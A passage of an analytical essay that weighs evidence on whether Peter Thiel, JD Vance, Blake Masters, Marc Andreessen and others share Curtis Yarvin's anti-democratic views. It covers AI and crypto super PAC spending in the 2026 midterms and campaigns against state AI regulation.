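The best-known evidence about Thiel comes from Yarvin's emails to Milo Yiannopoulos, a far-right media personality. The Baffler's *The Moldbug Variations* quotes them from BuzzFeed's reporting. After Yarvin wrote that he had been "coaching Thiel", Yiannopoulos agreed that Thiel needed guidance on politics. Yarvin answered, "Less than you might think!" He called Thiel "fully enlightened" and said he "just plays it very carefully".

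People who quote Yarvin's boast about coaching Thiel tend to leave out his partial retraction, that Thiel needed little guidance. If so, Thiel had reached his opinions without much help, and the email is better evidence of agreement than of influence. Even that evidence is secondhand, and Yarvin was showing off to an acquaintance. His remark that Thiel plays it carefully also makes the claim of agreement almost impossible to test, since Thiel's silence would then count in its favor. Thiel was certainly cautious about the friendship, and asked how dangerous it would be for people to link him to Yarvin. But he may have been hiding his agreement, or he may have been afraid that others would wrongly infer it.

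In the *Times* interview, Yarvin defined "fully enlightened" as "fully disenchanted", though the phrase sounds like a description of a convert. He gave that definition about eight years after the email, when it suited him to make the phrase sound milder, but it does fit his long-standing attack on the Cathedral.

An even weaker argument infers Thiel's views from those of candidates he funded. Max Chafkin's biography of Thiel, *The Contrarian*, calls Yarvin the "house political philosopher" of Thiel's movement. Jacobin (2022) says the label became more plausible when two Senate candidates Thiel had funded, Vance and Masters, expressed admiration for Yarvin during their campaigns. This argument works only if the candidates' admiration amounted to agreement and Thiel shared their opinions. Donors often fund candidates they disagree with on many issues.

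Thiel's own words are more useful evidence. The Nation presents his 2009 sentence about freedom and democracy as a burst of "Yarvinite glee", but it would be equally good evidence of his views if he and Yarvin had never met. Barton Gellman's 2023 profile of Thiel in *The Atlantic*, which the blog Balloon Juice quotes at length, describes his reaction to a Simon Denny sculpture he saw at an Auckland gallery in December 2017. The sculpture takes the form of a fantasy board game in which a hero who is recognizably Thiel fights a lion labeled "Fair Elections" and a dragon labeled "Democracy". Denny meant it as criticism, but Thiel loved it and told Gellman he had taken it as "sympathetic to roughly my side".

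At the same show, Thiel bought a portrait of Yarvin and gave it to him. The gift is evidence of friendship. Thiel's comment on the sculpture is better evidence about his politics, though some of his pleasure may have come from seeing himself as a knight.

None of this shows that Thiel wants a king. Gellman describes him as longing for great individuals to work their will on society, unconstrained by government or regulation. An absolute ruler could frustrate that wish at least as easily as a legislature could. When Gellman asked about the kind of strongman Yarvin favors, Thiel said he did not think it would work and expected it to look like Xi Jinping's China or Vladimir Putin's Russia. Predicting failure is not quite the same as objecting on principle, but it is a recorded disagreement with Yarvin's remedy. The objection therefore answers the charge that Thiel is a monarchist, but not the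 charge that he is hostile to democracy, which rests on his own statements.

### Vance's advice to Trump

Vance is the hardest case for the objection that citing Yarvin doesn't show agreement with him. *Who is Curtis Yarvin, the monarchist, anti-democracy blogger?* (Prokop, 2022) reports that Vance, then a Senate candidate, went on a conservative podcast in September 2021 to discuss what should be done with the United States. He said that "this guy, Curtis Yarvin" had written about some of these things, then advised Trump, if he won another term, to "fire every single mid-level bureaucrat" and every civil servant in the administrative state, and to replace them with "our people". If the courts stopped him, Trump should tell the country, "The Chief Justice has made his ruling. Now, let him enforce it."

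Andreessen borrowed a description from Yarvin, but Vance named Yarvin while recommending that a president dismiss government employees en masse and defy the courts. Both recommendations resemble parts of Yarvin's program. Mass dismissal is the core of RAGE ("Retire All Government Employees"), and Yarvin's chief executive would have full power, so judges could not overrule him.

A defender of Vance can point out that he could have reached both ideas without Yarvin. Trump had signed Schedule F eleven months earlier, and the taunt about the chief justice is an old line that people attribute to Andrew Jackson. The defender may well be right, but this addresses whether Yarvin influenced Vance, not whether Vance agrees with him. A politician who would have wanted to fire the civil service anyway can still agree with a writer he cites on the point. The phrase "some of these things" is also vague,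 and Vance did not say which of his proposals he had found in Yarvin. This matters less than it would for Andreessen, because Vance then stated the proposals as his own advice, so readers don't have to infer them from his associations.

Vance's agreement with Yarvin has limits. Unlike Yarvin, Vance did not propose to abolish elections, and he was running in one at the time. A party that expected to win elections might also replace officials with "our people" so that its orders were obeyed. But Vance's advice went well beyond a complaint about bureaucracy, because a president who ignores the courts removes one of the main protections for elections.

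Vance's later conduct is consistent with part of what he said in 2021. In February 2025, as vice president, he wrote on social media that judges aren't allowed to control "the executive's legitimate power". This is milder than his 2021 remarks, since a court could still decide which powers are legitimate, but he was still raising the subject after winning office. His greeting to Yarvin at the inauguration party, "reactionary fascist", is much less informative. It could be an ally's affectionate joke or a politician's way of keeping an awkward acquaintance at a distance.

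Masters had an even longer connection. Nearly a decade before Vance's podcast appearance, when Masters was a law student at Stanford, a friend asked him for book club suggestions. Masters emailed a link to Yarvin's posts arguing that a monarchy should replace the elected government, according to Prokop's article, as excerpted in Daily Kos' *The Thought Leader of the Tech Bro Monarchist Fascist Movement* (2022). On its own, the email shows only that he thought the posts worth discussing. When Masters was a candidate in 2022, he admired Yarvin, which makes agreement more likely because it shows that his interest had lasted for years. But it doesn't show whether he admired Yarvin's attack on the bureaucracy or his case for a king.

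## Does the tech right want deregulation or an end to democracy?

Defenders of the tech right say that its founders and investors turned to Trump because they wanted lighter regulation and faster growth, and that they do not oppose elections. Andreessen is the best test of this claim because he has explained his motives at length, published a statement of his beliefs and spent heavily on politics.

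### Andreessen's own account

Andreessen backed every Democratic presidential candidate from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton, apart from what he calls a detour to Mitt Romney in 2012. In his January 2025 interview with the Hoover Institution, he said Silicon Valley used to have an unspoken "Deal" with the Democrats. Founders could build companies, grow rich and give the money to philanthropy, and in return the press admired them and the government took their side. He says the Deal ended in 2013, when young employees at social media companies began pressing their employers about hate speech and misinformation.

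Andreessen was harsher about those employees in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* (2025), where he described the typical new Harvard graduate of 2013 as someone who thought capitalism and technology were evil. A technology blogger who quoted the passage replied that workers of all ages were coming to terms with their industry's effects on the world, and that Andreessen had mistaken this for radical Marxism. Either way, part of Andreessen's grievance is lost esteem, which deregulation would not restore.

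The rest of Andreessen's account is about policy. In a long extract from the Douthat interview in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, he says that the Biden administration tried to kill the cryptocurrency industry by suing companies without first defining the rules and by getting banks to drop their founders. He expected the same for artificial intelligence. Andreessen, whose firm makes its money by investing in start-ups, says that at a meeting in May 2024 senior White House staff told him and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, that two or three large companies would build AI under direct government control and that there would be no start-ups.

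This is Andreessen's account of a private meeting, and Douthat objected that the administration would have described its aim as leading the world in AI while keeping the technology from America's enemies. But the timing is consistent with his account, because two months later the partners endorsed Trump and said the future of their business was "literally at stake", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*. So Andreessen did not invent the business motive after the election to make his choice look respectable.

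In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, also from January 2025, Andreessen hoped for a new "roaring 20s" once the administration had taken the "government boot off the neck" of the technology industry. He called the Biden years "soft authoritarianism". In a column carried by The Japan Times (2025), Douthat similarly concluded that Andreessen saw Trump as a way to escape progressive ideology and, above all, regulation. The prospect of an unregulated Silicon Valley alarms populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

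Two of Andreessen's remarks in the Fridman interview don't fit a purely economic account. He said that it is not enough for America to be an "economic zone" with rising output. He also described the *New York Times*, Harvard and the Ford Foundation as agreeing on everything at any given moment, like a hive mind. That is close to Yarvin's theory of the Cathedral, though Andreessen does not credit Yarvin in the passage. He added that most people, even those of high status, adopt the opinions around them. If he is right, many of the founders who warmed to Trump in 2024 did so because the opinions around them had changed, and neither Yarvin nor regulation had much to do with it.

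### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen set out his beliefs in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), nine months before the endorsement. He lists "statism, authoritarianism, collectivism, central planning, socialism" among his enemies, and writes that technologically strong liberal democracies protect liberty and peace. He also relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning must fail because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people. That argument applies equally to Yarvin's chief executive, a single ruler who would lack the same knowledge.

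Readers who see neoreaction in the manifesto point to Nick Land, the British philosopher who gave the Dark Enlightenment its name. Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" to describe how markets and technology drive each other on. Land had been writing about capitalism in this vein since the 1990s, well before Yarvin had a blog, so borrowing the phrase does not commit anyone to monarchy. The manifesto ends with a list of more than 50 "patron saints", which does not include Yarvin. It does include Land, Burnham, the Italian theorist of elites Vilfredo Pareto and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, a futurist poet who helped write the Italian Fascists' first manifesto. But it also includes Adam Smith, Bertrand Russell and Brad DeLong, an economist who worked in Bill Clinton's Treasury.

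The manifesto is more revealing about regulation. Andreessen says that techno-optimism is "not a political philosophy", but Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer has a point, because Andreessen counts "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" as parts of a campaign against technology and life. He attacks experts for being unelected and unaccountable, which is a democratic complaint. But he wants the market to discipline companies, and he does not explain how much say voters should have over what those companies build.

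### The end of cheap money

The journalist Jacob Silverman gives a financial explanation in *Gilded Rage*, one of six books on technology and politics reviewed together in the magazine Compact in 2026. For most of the years after the 2008 crisis, interest rates were close to zero. Safe investments paid almost nothing, so investors poured money into venture capital. Low rates also made profits in the distant future worth nearly as much as profits now. At an interest rate of 1%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $91 today, but at 5% it is worth only about $61. When rates rose sharply in 2022 to fight inflation, companies that had promised distant profits lost much of their value, and new funding became scarce.

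Silverman argues that the industry then needed government help more than it needed better products, and that Trump would give it almost anything "for a fee". A federal contract or a favorable rule could replace some of the income that cheap money used to provide. On this view, the industry wanted government support as well as deregulation.

Silverman's account explains the timing of the industry's move into politics better than it explains Andreessen's opinions. Andreessen says he was already doubting the Democrats by 2018 or 2019, when interest rates were still low. Silverman's account also doesn't explain why the industry chose Trump, since companies can seek favors from either party, and the crypto industry has sought them from both.

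### What the money was for

Andreessen's firm is the largest known donor in the 2026 midterm elections. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* cites a *New York Times* analysis that puts the firm's contributions at more than $115.5 million. According to the Latin Times, that figure includes gifts by the two founders and compares with $102.9 million from George Soros and $85 million from Musk.

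Much of this money went to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. When it launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million in backing, would support candidates of both parties and would follow the policy positions of David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, and the same again in early 2026. The committee had raised $75.54 million by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Nearly all of it came from four people, with the two partners giving $50 million and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna giving another $25 million.

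The donors mainly wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) describes an industry trying to fend off a growing patchwork of state rules, and *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) adds that the super PACs meant to punish lawmakers who pushed for such rules. The crypto industry spent even more. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, counted $170.5 million from its super PACs, up from $130 million in 2024. Of the $170.5 million, about $125.5 million helped Republicans and $45 million helped Democrats.

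This pattern fits the deregulation account well. The committees wanted particular rules and paid politicians of both parties to support them, and donors seeking a monarchy would have little reason to give $45 million to Democrats. The firm also gave money to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, according to Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules. Trump had tried to overturn the 2020 election result. Donating to him shows that this attempt did not deter Andreessen, but not that Andreessen shares Trump's aim.

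AI and crypto super PACs spent about $250 million, but most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). The AI committees' biggest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). They had already changed tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Voters could still defeat the industry at the polls, though they could not see all of its money. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, as Citation Needed notes.

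None of these figures shows what the ordinary founder thinks. Compact's reviewer notes that 80% of technology chief executives donated to Hillary Clinton's side in 2016, and a 2017 survey of 600 leading technology people found that only 8% had voted for Trump. Those numbers predate the industry's turn to the right. The more recent data track money, and a few very rich people can change the totals even if no one else in Silicon Valley changes their mind.

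### An alliance with a strong state

Durán presents the tech right as a movement to end democracy, with Thiel as "the real power behind the throne" in Trump's second administration. Compact's reviewer finds this implausible, because Thiel stayed out of the 2024 campaign and has since spent much of his time lecturing on theology. This objection counts against the claim that Thiel directs the administration, but it counts less against the claim that he helped to shape it, since he funded Vance's Senate campaign in 2022.

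The reviewer's other objection is stronger. Durán traces Thiel's plans to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that predicted digital networks would break up large states. In his 2020 introduction to a new edition, Thiel conceded that the biggest development since 1997 had been the rise of China, a powerful centralized state. He also wrote that "AI is communist", because he thought it favored central control. Technology companies now seek defense contracts and ask for light regulation because, they argue, America must beat China. Crypto began as an escape from government money, but it is now closely tied to federal policy. The industry depends too heavily on Washington to be carrying out a plan to dissolve it.

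However, a strong state need not be democratic. Yarvin wants a government with undivided power, so allying with a dominant president fits that part of his program better than escaping to private islands would. The reviewer also thinks that much of the Trump-aligned tech sector wants contracts, partnerships and help for crypto investors "without even a pretense of democratic accountability".

Andreessen's own position illustrates the change. The enemies listed in his manifesto include regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators. Yet he told the Hoover Institution that a partner in his firm was about to run the federal personnel office, and according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* he now sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers. Presidents of both parties appoint business people to such posts, and neither job regulates venture capital. But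 he would have less reason to be so close to the government if he wanted only deregulation.

### "Democracy is fake"

Robert Michels, a German sociologist, proposed his "iron law of oligarchy" in 1911, after studying socialist parties that were supposed to be models of democracy. He argued that large organizations need full-time leaders, who then control information, money and appointments and are hard for ordinary members to replace. Burnham popularized this theory in America, and Andreessen has invoked it repeatedly.

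Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen’s Manifesto for Rule by the Few* quotes Andreessen as saying that the iron law of oligarchy "basically says democracy is fake". The article takes him to be arguing that, since a few people will always rule, the public should stop pretending otherwise and let Silicon Valley's builders lead. It compares his reasoning to Mussolini's justification of fascism.

The quotation supports only the first half of that argument. The conclusion that engineers and investors should rule is Jacobin's reading of him, and it does not follow from Michels's theory. If elites always govern, one could equally conclude that voters need strong courts, a free press and regular elections so they can at least remove one elite from power. Burnham himself concluded that freedom depends on the right to oppose whoever holds power.

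Jacobin is right that the belief can have practical effects. Someone who believes democracy is fake has little reason to worry that a policy takes power away from voters, because he thinks they never had any. Andreessen does not hold this view consistently. He agreed with Robinson that DOGE was part of a "renewal of democracy", and said that a president with popular support can get much of what he wants through Congress. This is a populist view of democracy, in which voters choose a leader and the leader prevails. It keeps elections, which Yarvin would abolish, but leaves less room for independent agencies and other limits on the winner.

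### Deregulation that takes power from voters

David Golumbia, a scholar of digital culture who died in 2023, thought the choice between deregulation and opposition to democracy was a false one. In *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), he examines the belief that digital technology is or should be beyond the control of democratic governments. Few people who hold this belief say they oppose democracy, and many on the left once thought the internet would improve democracy. Golumbia argues that the belief is anti-democratic whatever its holders intend, because it frees a few companies from laws that protect everyone else. One of his examples is the legal principle that computer code is a form of speech, which prevents lawmakers from regulating much of what software companies do.

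Golumbia's argument goes too far as a general rule. Every constitutional right limits what a majority can do, and most democrats are glad that legislatures cannot ban newspapers. Repealing a regulation is not undemocratic either, if an elected legislature does it and a later one can restore it. The argument is strongest where companies try to prevent elected bodies from making rules at all.

The campaign against state AI laws shows the difference. Congress can override state law, and if it replaced the states' rules with federal ones, voters would still control AI policy through Congress. In May 2025, however, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws and put no federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. If it had survived, a state legislature elected on a promise to regulate AI could not have kept that promise.

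A company might support such a ban only to avoid the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules. Its motive would then be the one defenders of the tech right describe, but voters would still have lost control over something important. The loss would have been limited, and nothing like Yarvin's plan, because Congress could have repealed the ban later. Still, a policy can weaken democratic control even when its supporters sincerely want growth and deregulation.

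### Andreessen, Thiel, Karp and Musk

These arguments do not apply equally to everyone on the tech right. In *How liberals lost tech*, an essay in The Argument, McGillis (2026) accepts that Andreessen and Horowitz seem to have joined Trump because the Democrats had turned against markets and Silicon Valley's libertarian temperament. He reports that the technology writer Jasmine Sun has seen "a sense of embarrassment" among such people after a year of Trump. That would make sense if they had wanted a business deal and got less than they expected, though Andreessen's firm has kept donating.

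McGillis thinks Thiel is different because he sincerely dislikes established institutions, including the Democratic Party and much of the technology industry, and has done so since long before Biden's presidency. In a January 2020 email, Thiel complained of a "broken generational compact", which McGillis takes to mean that older Americans have prospered while younger ones feel shut out. People who think like this ally with Trump because of his populism, not in spite of it. Populists usually attack institutions in the voters' name, so hostility to institutions doesn't necessarily mean hostility to democracy. But Thiel has also written that freedom and democracy are incompatible, so a desire for deregulation explains him much less well than it explains Andreessen.

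Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, is further from Yarvin than either of them. According to Michael Steinberger's biography, reviewed in Compact, Karp has always described the company's mission as defending the West and liberal democracy. He wants engineers to work closely with the government, as scientists did under Franklin Roosevelt during the Second World War. The reviewer calls him a Cold War liberal born too late. Yet Palantir's work for the immigration authorities and the Israeli military has repeatedly caused controversy.

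Musk's power depends even less on a theory of government. Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff argue in *Muskism* that he never wanted to escape governments, because he saw them as a source of profit. His rocket company, SpaceX, depends on public contracts and makes governments depend on it in turn. In September 2022, his control of Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, reportedly let him affect the course of the war in Ukraine. Voters cannot remove Musk. They can replace the officials who sign contracts with SpaceX, but the more a government relies on its satellites, the harder it is for new officials to change supplier.
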